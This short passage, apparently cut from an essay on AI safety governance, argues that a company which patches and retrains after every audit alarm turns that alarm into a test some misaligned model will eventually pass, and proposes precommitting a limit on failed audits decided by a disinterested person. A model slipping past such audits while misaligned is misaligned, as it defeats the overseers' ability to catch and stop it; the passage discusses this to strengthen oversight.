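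That cost is highest when the alarm suggests that the whole approach is unsafe, which is when Yudkowsky thought fallback measures were most useful. If a company responds to every warning by patching and trying again, its alarm gradually becomes a test that some misaligned model will pass. The company could guard against this by deciding before training begins how many failed audits will end the project, and by giving that decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release.
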